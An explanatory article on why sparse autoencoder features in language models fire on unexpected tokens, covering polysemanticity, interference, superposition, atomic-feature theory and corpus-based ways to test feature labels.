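# Why a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Fires on an Unexpected Token: Several Meanings or a False Trigger

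## What a feature is and what an unexpected firing can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand, called features. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Large SAEs have millions of features, each with a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", for the kind of text on which it becomes active, or fires. A label is a guess based on examples of text that activates the feature, so a feature will sometimes fire on a word that its label does not cover. The feature may stand for several unrelated things, or it may have fired on an input that only resembles the usual one. There are other explanations too, and telling them apart takes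 some knowledge of how an SAE works and where its labels come from.

### From text to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds information to that vector, much of it drawn from other tokens in the text. The running total is called the "residual stream", which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare to a shared memory that every layer can read and add to. A token's vector after a given layer is the model's activation at that token and layer. The activation for the word "bank" differs from sentence to sentence because it holds information about the surrounding words.

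The SAE receives one such vector, h, which has n entries. Its first half, the encoder, computes

z = φ(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix of m rows and n columns, with m much larger than n, and b is a vector of m constants. The function φ sets negative entries to zero; in some designs it keeps only the k largest entries and sets all the others to zero. Each entry of the result, z, is the activation of one feature. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the features:

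ĥ = Dz + c

D is a matrix of n rows and m columns, and c is a vector of n constants. Column i of D is the decoder direction of feature i. When the feature fires, it contributes this vector multiplied by its activation. In the standard design, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term is the error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations at a rate λ, which drives most entries of z to zero.

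SAEs vary greatly in size. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The model's activations have 768 entries, and the SAE has 6,144 features, of which exactly 8 fire on any token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The decomposition is therefore approximate and can leave out a good part of the information in the model's activations at a token.

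In the standard design, one comparison determines whether feature i fires. The encoder multiplies h by row i of W, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the total exceeds −bᵢ, the feature fires, and its activation is the excess. Very many different vectors pass this test. The feature's concept, such as bridges or Arabic script, is not part of the test, and people infer it afterwards from the texts on which the feature fired.

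### How a feature gets its label

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual procedure for labeling a feature and testing the label. A language model, the explainer, receives a small set of passages on which the feature fired most strongly and writes a label describing what they share. Another language model, the judge, then tries to predict from the label how the feature behaves on texts the explainer has not seen.

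The passages on which a feature fires most strongly are a poor sample of all the passages on which it fires. Kerrigan and colleagues show this with a feature whose highest activations all concern nuclear weapons. At lower strength it also fires on "troops" sent to Afghanistan and Iraq, on an "attack" that Israeli media reported and on a "threat" from Pakistan, so "nuclear weapons" would be too narrow a label and "international conflict" would be better. Another of their features fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle. At lower strength it fires on space probes, but also on "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space and on "enterprise" in the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise". A few words of context can be too little to decide whether a firing is unexpected. Kerrigan and colleagues take "enterprise" to mean the aircraft carrier and count the firing as off-topic, but the phrase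 comes from a science and technology article and the feature fires at similar strength on a mention of Star Trek fans, so the starship seems at least as likely.

One remedy is to show the explainer weaker examples too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest passages and five more from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. This helps with common meanings but less with rare ones. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test texts for the judge will probably contain neither, and then the test cannot expose a label that omits one of them.

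Labels can also be too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had been labeled "belt". Texts about belts, written to fit that label, mostly failed to activate the feature. Most labeling procedures also allow only one description per feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had marked as possibly having one meaning. When the procedure allowed several descriptions, the neuron received separate ones for quantities and periods of time, for personal experiences, and for indefinite articles.

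### Five explanations for one firing

In an invented example, a feature is labeled "rivers", and the passages that activate it most strongly concern floods, estuaries and muddy banks. It then fires on "bank" in the sentence "the bank approved the loan". The sentence stands alone, so no earlier paragraph could have mentioned a river. Earlier text can affect activations. Users of the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built sometimes pasted a snippet back in and got different activations, because the original ones had depended on text outside the snippet.

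The feature may be polysemantic, meaning it fires reliably for two or more unrelated concepts, in this case rivers and lending. It would then also fire on other sentences about loans, including those without the word "bank". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives a clear example of polysemanticity, a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAEs are used largely to separate such mixtures, but their training objective doesn't guarantee that they succeed.

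Alternatively, the feature may represent a single concept that is broader than its label. For example, the concept might be something like "stores and flows", which includes reservoirs, pipelines, cash flow and credit, with rivers producing the highest activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for transit infrastructure that fires on bridges, tunnels and an aqueduct. An explainer that had seen only the bridges would have labeled it "bridges", and the first tunnel would have looked like a mistake. The explainer may also have no ready word for the concept, in which case the things it covers will look unrelated.

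A word-form feature would fire on "bank" whatever the word means. It could still be labeled "rivers" if most of its top passages happened to concern riverbanks. Measurements in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) suggest that features that respond to a word regardless of its meaning are common. One example in the paper is feature 5132 of an SAE for GPT-2, whose published label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa found that it fires about equally on different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and concluded that it encodes word form. Their figures show that the label is wrong, but the conclusion about word form is less certain because the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that fires so often may show little difference between a word's senses whatever it responds to.

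The sentence may also be a false trigger, meaning an input that fires the feature although it contains none of the concepts the feature reliably responds to. This can happen by accident when the directions of other concepts in the sentence overlap slightly with the feature's direction and together push it over its threshold. Other sentences about loans would then mostly not fire the feature. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes a comparable fault for images, where a feature meant for one object can fire on unrelated patches that share low-level traits with it. Someone can also craft a false trigger deliberately, e.g., by adding words or characters to the sentence until the feature fires.

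Whether a firing is false depends on what the feature actually responds to, not on its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that standard selection methods identify as "reasoning" features and inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Under the label "reasoning", these activations are false triggers. But if a feature fires on "wait" wherever the word appears, it is responding reliably to the word itself, and its label is wrong.

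Finally, the activation may be weak background noise. Suppose the feature's activation reaches 8 on passages about rivers and 0.2 on "bank" in the loan sentence. The feature has still fired by the usual definition, which counts any activation above zero. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues measured how often the tokens it fired on were Arabic script. The share was 81% across all firings, 25% among the faintest, and 98% above an activation of 5. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, so even a faint firing carries some information. An SAE with a fixed quota arguably has another source of noise, because if exactly 8 features must fire on every token, some will fire on tokens they fit poorly.

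This is a working division, and its categories are not sharply separated. Whether "rivers" and "lending" are two concepts or two parts of one depends on how finely one divides concepts. Zhang and Wang therefore hold that evidence for a single meaning depends on the chosen level of detail, the texts in the test, and the language models that write and judge the labels. Puri and colleagues accept a feature that covers several unrelated topics as long as its description names them all, so they do not need to decide where one concept ends and another begins. More than one explanation can also apply at once, for example when a polysemantic feature is noisy at low strength.

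The division still separates more cases than the usual question of whether the feature has several meanings or the firing is an anomaly. That question omits concepts broader than the label, word-form features and noise. In practice, people mistake broad concepts and word-form features for second meanings, and noise for an anomaly.

### Polysemanticity, polysemy and superposition

Polysemy is a property of words. "Bank" is polysemous because it can mean a lender or the edge of a river. Polysemanticity is a property of a unit inside a network, such as a neuron or an SAE feature. Either can occur without the other. For example, a feature for the word form "bank" responds to a polysemous word but is not polysemantic. A feature for Socrates and Los Angeles is polysemantic, although no polysemous word is involved. Someone who tests a feature only on sentences with the word "bank" cannot tell whether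 it represents the word form or the concepts of both a lender and a river's edge.

Templeton and colleagues describe superposition as the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space, and fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If this is right, many neurons will respond to mixtures of concepts. Superposition is therefore one possible cause of polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without it.

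Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict the next token in four equally likely situations, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain there and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two answers, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition. This argument does not directly apply to SAE features, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations and its error is measured differently.

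### What the answer changes for someone who uses the feature

Bricken and colleagues say that features can be used to monitor a network for a concept and to change its behaviour in predictable ways. For monitoring, suppose someone uses the "rivers" feature to count passages about rivers. If the feature also stands for lending, the user can change the label to "rivers; lending" and check separately for financial text. The errors remain, but the user knows where to expect them. If the feature stands for a broader concept or a word form, the user can correct the label in the same way. If the unexpected firings are noise, the user can ignore activations below some cut-off, but this will also miss real mentions that activate the feature only weakly.

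Revising the feature's description doesn't fix a false trigger, because we can't predict from a description of what the feature reliably responds to which other inputs will activate it. We can estimate how often accidental false triggers occur in ordinary text, but that estimate is of little use for crafted ones, since people can write as many as they like.

Steering, which means adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while it writes, reverses some of these priorities. A false trigger is an encoder error, so the decoder direction may still push the model only towards rivers. A second meaning is more of a concern, because steering may also make the model write about loans. Steering with a word-form feature may produce the word without the concept. Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a feature that detects "wait" can change a model's style by making it write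 "wait" more often, without indicating that the feature represents reflection or backtracking.

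## Theory: how a feature comes to answer to unrelated inputs

Which texts push a feature's encoder total over its threshold depends on how the model stores concepts. Most theories of SAE features start from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model gives each concept a direction and that the activation at a token is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present:

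h = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + …

Here aⱼ is the direction of concept j, a vector of length 1, and sⱼ is the strength of that concept at the token. With w for the feature's row of encoder weights, the total becomes

w·h = s₁(w·a₁) + s₂(w·a₂) + s₃(w·a₃) + …

The feature's overlap with concept j is w·aⱼ. If w also has length 1, the overlap is 1 when w and aⱼ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Interference is the part of the total that comes from concepts other than the feature's own. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that spurious activations become more likely as the overlaps become more positive.

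### Two routes past one threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a polysemantic feature points midway between the directions for rivers and lending, which are at right angles. Its overlap with each direction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Either concept alone at strength 1 therefore gives a total of 0.71, and the feature fires at 0.21, the amount above the threshold.

Suppose a feature's direction matches the concept of rivers exactly but also overlaps by 0.2 with each of three other concepts: lending, institutions and official decisions. At strength 2, any one of these contributes 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the feature doesn't fire. In "the bank approved the loan" all three may be present, and together they contribute 1.2, which gives an activation of 0.7. A real river at strength 1 contributes 1 and gives an activation of only 0.5, so the feature fires more strongly on the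 loan sentence than on an ordinary mention of a river.

We therefore can't identify the kind of feature from the strength of an unexpected activation, but we can identify it by removing the concepts one at a time. The polysemantic feature keeps firing until we remove lending. The rivers feature drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when we remove any one of the three concepts, and stops firing when only one is left.

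This is harder with real text. Lending at strength 3 would contribute 0.6 through an overlap of 0.2, enough to fire the rivers feature on its own, so we need to know how much each unit of strength adds (0.71 or 0.2) as well as whether one concept suffices. We can't read those strengths directly, and deleting a word usually changes several concepts at once. Some overlaps are also negative, so deleting a concept could even raise the activation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that contributions from several active features can reinforce or cancel one another.

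Interference can also stop a feature from firing. In a simulation in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding the decoder directions of randomly chosen features to a model's activations turned off some features that had been active. This effect could explain some, but not all, of the losses that the paper reports for real prompts. So if a feature stops firing after an edit, the edit may have removed what triggered it or added something that interferes with it.

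### Common and unusual combinations

An SAE with more features than dimensions can't keep all its directions at right angles, so some interference is unavoidable. One way to reduce it is explaining away, which means giving less weight to the evidence for one feature when other active features already account for that evidence. The standard encoder computes each feature's weighted sum separately, so it can't make this adjustment for each text and has to rely on weights and thresholds fixed in training.

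Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much interference the features of a trained SAE produce on actual text. For two features i and j they define it as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the overlap between the two decoder directions, π is how often both features fire on the same input, and M is the average product of their activations when they do. Two features with a large overlap that never fire together have no interference in this sense. A given value of I can come from a weak interaction that happens all the time or from a strong one that is rare.

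Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. As training went on, the overall overlap between directions rose while interference on the text fell from its peak, probably because training mostly separates features that often fire together and leaves other overlaps alone. They also show that a feature's constant b can offset the average interference it receives, but not the particular amount on each input. Their derivations cover only features that are already active, so they do not give the rate at which interference pushes silent features over the threshold.

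If training deals mainly with common combinations of features, uncommon ones should cause more trouble. Wilkinson and Anley tested this idea in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition* (NCC Group), using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They forced nearly 40 features through a layer with only two dimensions. On ordinary test images, accuracy was only slightly lower than in a parallel branch without the narrow layer (94.3% against 95.8%). They then made images that combined features of two different digits, which the training images never did. Features of a third digit were inactive before the narrow layer but became active after it, and the network classified the image as that third digit. The branch without the narrow layer still favoured one of the two digits present, so the error came from the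 compression.

Two dimensions is an extreme case. Wilkinson and Anley also simulated larger spaces with independent concepts. In 512 dimensions, the angle between a concept and its closest neighbor averaged about 78 degrees, which is an overlap of about 0.2, as in the example above. They found higher overlaps in one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The average feature's largest overlap was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. Four concepts with an overlap of 0.25 would together match the full strength of the feature's own concept.

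Wilkinson and Anley did not test this on a large model, and they don't claim that large models are easy to fool this way. For it to work, a language model would have to gather all the unusual concepts at a single token. Some of the overlaps in Gemma Scope may also link related concepts, in which case a firing would be less of an error. Their figures describe decoder directions, but the encoder determines which features fire. When Costa and Tolooshams gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, features that often fired strongly together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder overlaps stayed near zero. The Gemma Scope figures may therefore overstate interference between features that commonly occur together. We have less reason to expect the encoder to limit interference between features that rarely occur together.

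### Mixed features without superposition

The feature midway between rivers and lending pointed between two concepts at right angles. Two dimensions have room for both, so crowding did not cause the overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper behind much of the current theory, supports its crowding account by noting that its small trained models contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do. But crowding is not the only possible cause, as the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues showed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that a model may have no more concepts than dimensions and still store them in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

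An SAE learns its own directions, so such a rotation should not be a problem. But a limit on how many features may fire can still lead it to mix concepts. Suppose some articles mention tennis, some mention strawberries, and some (about Wimbledon) mention both. The two concepts' directions are at right angles, and each concept always has strength 1 when present. The SAE has two features, but only one may fire per article. With one feature for tennis and one for strawberries, the SAE misses one concept in every article that mentions both, for a squared error of 1. If a share p of the articles mention both, the average error is p.

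If the tennis feature instead points midway between tennis and strawberries, it reconstructs the Wimbledon articles perfectly, and the strawberry feature still does the same for articles about strawberries alone. Articles about tennis alone come out as half tennis and half strawberries, for a squared error of 0.5. If the remaining articles divide evenly between the two subjects, the average error is (1 − p)/4. The mixed feature therefore gives a lower error when p exceeds one fifth, even though the two concepts are unrelated outside Wimbledon and there is no superposition.

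*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports this kind of failure in SAEs trained on artificial data. When the SAE was limited to too few active features at once, it mixed correlated concepts even though their directions were exactly orthogonal. Adding small overlaps between the concepts made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern. Some polysemantic features may therefore reflect the SAE's settings more than the underlying language model.

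In the tennis example, the mixed feature fires on every article that mentions tennis, but never on strawberries alone, because the strawberry feature then takes the only place. Its decoder direction still combines both concepts, so someone who looked only at the direction would call it polysemantic. If they had labeled it "tennis" from its firings alone, they would be surprised when steering with it brought up strawberries.

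### The theory of atomic features

If some features are mixtures, they may be mixtures of simpler directions, called atoms. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes a stricter version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model builds every representation from a fixed set of atoms and needs at most K of them for any one text. It proves that, if the texts are varied enough, any smaller set of directions that describes the same representations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K directions for a text.

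Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom. A second theorem shows that a small SAE with low enough error still recovers the most common atoms, as long as it may use the right number of features per text and no atom occurs only alongside another. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a limited vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then have trouble describing a tree on its own.

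A learned direction that is not an atom is, in their terms, a molecule, a sum of atoms with different weights. Nobody has a list of the true atoms, so they use the features of their largest SAE, which has 131,072, as stand-ins. Their main example is a feature in an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a Gemini model that turns a whole text into a single vector. (The feature therefore fires on texts, not tokens.) They looked for the stand-in atom closest to the feature's decoder direction, then for the one closest to what remained, refitting the weights each time, until little was left over. The result has 17 terms and begins

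0.68 × the word "transform" + 0.20 × the Transformers franchise + 0.17 × change + 0.16 × electrical transformers + 0.06 × combined mathematical transforms + …

The 17 terms account for about 95% of the direction's squared length. By a rough calculation, 17 directions picked in the same way from 131,072 random ones would account for only about an eighth, so the fit isn't just a result of having many directions to choose from. But both SAEs learned from the same texts, so we'd expect their directions to have more in common than random ones do.

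The larger SAE has a separate feature for each of the five. The question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", about the franchise's robots, activates the mixed feature in the small SAE. In the large one, it activates the franchise feature at 0.242 and does not activate the features for the word and for change. A text explaining what an electrical transformer is activates the electrical feature most strongly, at 0.299, and the feature for the word at 0.165. Peng and colleagues describe the franchise feature as the only one of the five that the Autobots question activates, but their figures also show the electrical feature firing at 0.032, so the separation is not perfect. These examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how clean the five features are across ordinary text.

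The small SAE's feature can't be just a word-form feature for "transform", of the kind that Ait Hou and Hwa describe, because it fires on texts that don't contain that string. One is the Autobots question, and another asks about the type of steel core used in electrical transformers without naming them. The shared word is still a plausible reason why an SAE with too few features would group these concepts together.

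The weights in the sum are a poor guide to what fires the feature. Change has a weight of 0.17 in the mixed feature's direction, but many texts that activate the larger SAE's feature for change do not activate the mixed one. Texts about the franchise do fire it, even though the franchise has a weight of only 0.20, the same size as the accidental overlaps in the rivers example. The franchise is a second meaning because texts about it fire the feature without help from the other concepts, not because of its weight.

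Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on SAEs of nine sizes, trained on the Gemini model and an Nvidia model. The first was that features of small SAEs should persist in larger ones. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a close match in every larger SAE. The second was that SAEs trained on different texts should share many features. They shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the overlap never exceeded 15% for principal component analysis, an older method for finding the main directions of variation in data. The third was that large SAEs should recover broad concepts and their subdivisions at the same time. On lists of word prefixes, places and species, the two largest sizes recovered both best.

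These results support the existence of stable features that do not depend on the size of the SAE, but they provide less evidence about why mixed features arise. Peng and colleagues offer their account of molecules, including the "transform" example, as an illustration and leave systematic tests to others. Size may not be the main remedy either, because their largest SAEs could also use more features per text (128, compared with as few as 32 for the smaller ones). In one of their examples, a feature for words beginning with "a" broke up in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest, but it no longer broke up when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest. That agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*. Peng and colleagues have also yet to test the theory on the token-by-token activations from which most SAEs learn.

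### Overlap that carries information

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can also help. They trained a small network to compress and then recover a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". The network could hardly recover "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved its recovery in 81% of the test passages that contained it. In similar passages without "Beatles", the threshold suppressed most of the false signal.

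This complicates removing concepts one at a time. If an SAE feature for the Beatles works in the same way, deleting the band members' surnames could stop it from firing even though "Beatles" is still in the sentence. The feature would then seem to need several unrelated concepts to push it over its threshold, when it is detecting its own concept with help from related ones. We don't know how often this happens in practice. The network in the experiment reads only which words are present and, unlike the usual SAE, uses the same weights to compress and to recover.

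*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that overlapping directions encode how concepts combine. "Surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", and on this view a model has to store such relations in the same space as the concepts. A unit that responds to both "late" and "party" might then be computing something like "fashionable".

To test the idea, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a component that predicts the SAE's errors from its active features. The component reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of that correction came from a part that only adds up weighted features. In such a sum, "surprise" contributes the same amount whether it occurs with "birthday" or "diagnosis", so the sum can't represent the relation between the words. Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn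 some of this part of the correction. The remaining 4.5% depended on products of features. In another experiment, changing one unit of the added component affected formal and emotional words differently, and the effects did not simply add up (p = 0.027). Claflin had chosen that unit from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to formality and emotion. This is some evidence that combinations of features matter in one layer of one model, but not that they explain most overlap or most polysemantic features.

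### What each account predicts

If a feature is a mixture of concepts, its unexpected firings should form recognisable groups in a large body of text, and any one of the concepts should be enough to trigger it. A larger SAE, or one allowed to use more features at once, should often have separate features for these concepts. Steering with the mixed feature should bring up several of the concepts, though the tennis example shows that a feature's firings and its steering effects needn't match.

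If interference causes the unexpected firings, they should be scattered, with no common subject. Rewording the sentence or removing a concept or two should often stop the feature from firing, and unusual combinations of concepts should trigger it more readily than ordinary text does. Steering with the feature should mostly produce its own concept. Interference can also cause strong activations, so an activation cut-off will not remove every case.

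If overlap encodes relations, the feature should also need two or more concepts at once, and removing any one should silence it, as it would under interference. But here the feature should fire whenever the same concepts occur together, however the sentence is worded, and more strongly than expected from their separate contributions. If the overlap is the helpful kind that Prieto and colleagues found, related context should strengthen the feature's response to its own concept but seldom make it fire without that concept. A word-form feature should not fire on synonyms of its word.

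Similarity between embeddings is less useful for telling these accounts apart. Related concepts can have overlapping directions because they form one broad concept, because they occur together, or because an SAE has mixed them, and the similarity score would be high in all three cases. It is also hard to interpret a feature's failure to fire on a text that fits its label, because a more specific feature may have fired in its place, a problem known as feature absorption. Interventions can show how a feature affects the model's output, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a successful intervention does not establish that the model has more concepts than dimensions. An experiment could therefore confirm that a feature has two meanings without showing whether the second came from superposition, correlated concepts or the settings of the SAE.

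## Reading a feature's activations across a corpus

Checking whether similar firings occur elsewhere in ordinary text can help distinguish interference from a second concept, a broader concept or a word form. The simplest way to do this is to run the language model and the SAE over a large corpus and store every token on which the feature fires, with its activation, the surrounding passage and the source document.

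### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most people interpret a feature from its 10 or 20 strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning in those examples but have others that appear only at lower activation strengths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) counted which tokens activated one raw dimension of a small language model's residual stream in each range of strength. Apostrophes made up a large share of the tokens in the upper range but accounted for very little of the middle and lower ranges, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would have mistaken the dimension for an apostrophe detector.

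The same count gave a different result for feature 556 of Cunningham and colleagues' SAE. Most of the tokens that activated it were apostrophes, especially at high activation strengths. Weaker activations tended to be on similar tokens, such as other punctuation. They found this feature by looking for ones that fired strongly on an apostrophe in a test sentence, so the result shows that such clean features exist, but not how common they are.

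A bias towards strong examples also affects the scores researchers give labels. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write each label from five of the 20 strongest fragments of text, then had GPT-3.5 use the label to predict activations on five more strong fragments and five random ones. The labels scored much lower on random fragments alone. Part of the drop comes from small samples, because a few hundred tokens of random text will often contain no strong activation. But a mixed test also gives a label credit for separating strong activations from none, which is easy and barely tests whether the label fits the weak activations in between.

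One of their labels is "the number '5'", with a note that the feature also has moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. GPT-4 could include the names because it received the activation of every token in each fragment, even the weak activations.

### Sampling across the whole range

Suppose the "rivers" feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus, and 100 of these are in passages about loans. None of the 100 is among the 20 strongest firings. A random sample of 50 firings has about a 40% chance of including a loan passage, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Sampling by strength is more efficient if the loan firings are all about equally strong. If they lie in a range of strengths that contains 500 firings, ten random examples from that range have an 89% chance of including at least one loan firing.

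Bricken and colleagues divided the activations of each feature or neuron into 11 intervals of equal width, from zero to the maximum, and drew examples from all of them. One team member scored 412 intervals for how well their examples fit a single interpretation, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. Even for features, intervals with stronger activations fit better than those with weaker ones.

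Another option is to rank all the firings by strength and divide them into tenths, or deciles. Strong activations are rare, so intervals of equal width contain very different numbers of firings, while deciles put most of the strong ones in the top tenth. Either method can reveal a second subject, but to estimate that subject's share of all firings, one has to weight each interval by the number of firings in it.

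### Locating the unexpected token

The strength of the unexpected firing is the first thing to check once the record exists. Suppose "bank" in the loan sentence activates the rivers feature at 2, and the feature's maximum is 10. If nearly all other firings close to 2 concern rivers, 2 is a normal strength for the feature's own concept, and background noise is an unlikely explanation. If the firings near 2 have no common subject, noise or interference is more plausible.

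The next step is to count by token, calculating both the share of the feature's firings that fall on "bank" and the share of "bank" occurrences on which the feature fires. The first might be 5% and the second 95% if the feature fires on almost every "bank" but also on many other words. A list of firings gives only the first share. The second also requires counting the occurrences of "bank" on which the feature did not fire.

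The second share helps distinguish a word-form feature from one that responds to a word only in certain contexts. Feature 556, for example, fires on only some apostrophes. Cunningham and colleagues found two other features that respond to apostrophes in different settings, such as "we'll" and "don't". In one of their larger SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Counting the tokens that activate these features would not distinguish them.

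Counting by token can also make a consistent feature look inconsistent. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Hebrew whose strong activations include spaces and punctuation marks, which look like errors until one reads the text around them. The model also splits certain Arabic letters into two tokens. The Arabic-script feature usually fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first.

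Cunningham and colleagues note that counting by token works best for features that fire on a small set of tokens. For other features, someone has to group the passages by subject, by reading them or using a tool such as sentence embeddings.

### How Anthropic measured specificity in 2023 and 2024

To measure how often the Arabic-script feature fired on Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues needed to classify millions of tokens without reading them. They used a likelihood proxy, which gives each piece of text s the score

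log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

The score is positive if s is more likely in Arabic script than in the corpus as a whole. The shares given earlier for this feature (81% of all its firings, 25% of the faintest and 98% of the strongest) come from this score. Arabic script is so rare in the corpus that these shares are roughly 620, 190 and 750 times what a feature firing at random would produce.

The correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. Correlation falls when the feature fires on non-Arabic text or fails to fire on Arabic text. In a handful of random examples, the feature failed to fire on the Arabic prefix for "the" five times, and each time another Arabic feature fired instead.

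For three other features the correlations were 0.80 (DNA sequences), 0.55 (Hebrew) and 0.38 (base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits). Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure for base64 mostly to the proxy, which was so broad that it also gave high scores to hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate feature. The DNA proxy was too narrow and missed sequences containing a space, such as "TGG AGT". In all but two of the disagreements they examined, the error was in the proxy. In one case, the feature fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before any DNA letters. DNA should follow that prefix, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting it. A firing that looks false can therefore come from a standard that is too strict, or from a feature that predicts what comes next.

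Characters alone can't identify a concept such as tourist attractions, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model to rate activations. Claude 3 Opus used a rubric to grade how well the text matched the feature's description, for about 1,000 activations of each of four features (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure). It rated all the strongly activating texts as highly consistent with the description, and the match weakened as activations fell. At low activations, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on other bridges and monuments, and the transit feature fired on instructions for which through-holes to use for particular parts.

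Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this decline. A weaker activation may represent lower confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong. Any of these would produce the same pattern of grades. They chose the four features because they were easy to describe. For a random selection of features, they report only that activations were significantly more specific than those of neurons.

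Both studies start from a description of the feature, so a poor description can make a consistent feature look unspecific. Later studies removed the description from the test, separated rules about meaning from rules about form, and compared results with those from untrained models.

### Rating the passages without a label

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, asked whether a rater can recognise a feature's pattern directly from examples. In their intruder task, the rater sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to find the intruder, the one that does not activate the feature. The other four come from the same decile of activation strength and have their activating tokens highlighted, while the intruder has randomly chosen tokens highlighted. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

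Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves, on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85), though it tended to score them lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human raters agreed about equally well (a correlation of 0.87).

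These results show that people can recognise a pattern in many features without a label, even when the features activate weakly. The scores for individual features are rough, because the human raters saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most of them. With 15 sets, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Raters who had designed the task may also have done better than other people would.

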